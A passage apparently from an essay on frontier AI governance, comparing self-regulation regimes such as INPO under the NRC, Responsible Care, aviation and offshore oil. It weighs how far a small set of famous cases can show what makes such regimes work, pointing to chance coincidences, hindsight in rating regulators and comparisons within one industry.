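INPO is the closest match that seems to have worked. Its main advantages over frontier AI are inspectors who can verify what they are told and a regulator with the power to close a plant. King and Lenox similarly compare INPO with Responsible Care, and quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) attributes the success of nuclear self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation. The MAX case also shows that a regulator's legal powers achieve little if it does not know what the company knows.

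The pattern is plausible, but the table cannot prove it. Besides having the NRC's backing, INPO differed from Responsible Care in its number of members, how much they competed with each other, and its access to their plants. Any of these differences could explain the better result. The cases in the table are also famous, mostly for their disasters, so a private regime that quietly prevented accidents would be less likely to appear in it.

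With so few cases, coincidences are easy to find. Suppose that one of five regimes succeeds, and that each of ten unrelated features happens to belong to just one of the five. The chance that at least one of those features belongs to the successful regime by luck alone is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Anyone who went looking for the secret of its success would probably find one.

Hindsight also affects the table. In 2011, when the Deepwater Horizon commission was praising the FAA's use of company engineers, an analyst would have had good reason to write "strong" for aviation in the last column. The backstop's weakness became obvious only after the crashes. If backstops are rated by whether disaster followed, strong ones will always appear to prevent disasters.

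Comparisons within an industry are more informative because they hold more things constant. The same oil companies had fewer deaths per hour worked in European waters than in American ones. Electric utilities built INPO under NRC oversight, but they successfully opposed regulation of the toxic ash from their coal-fired plants and relied on a voluntary plan. In 2008, an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. Coal ash and reactors are very different hazards, so this contrast is only suggestive, but it is harder to attribute to some industries caring more about safety than others.
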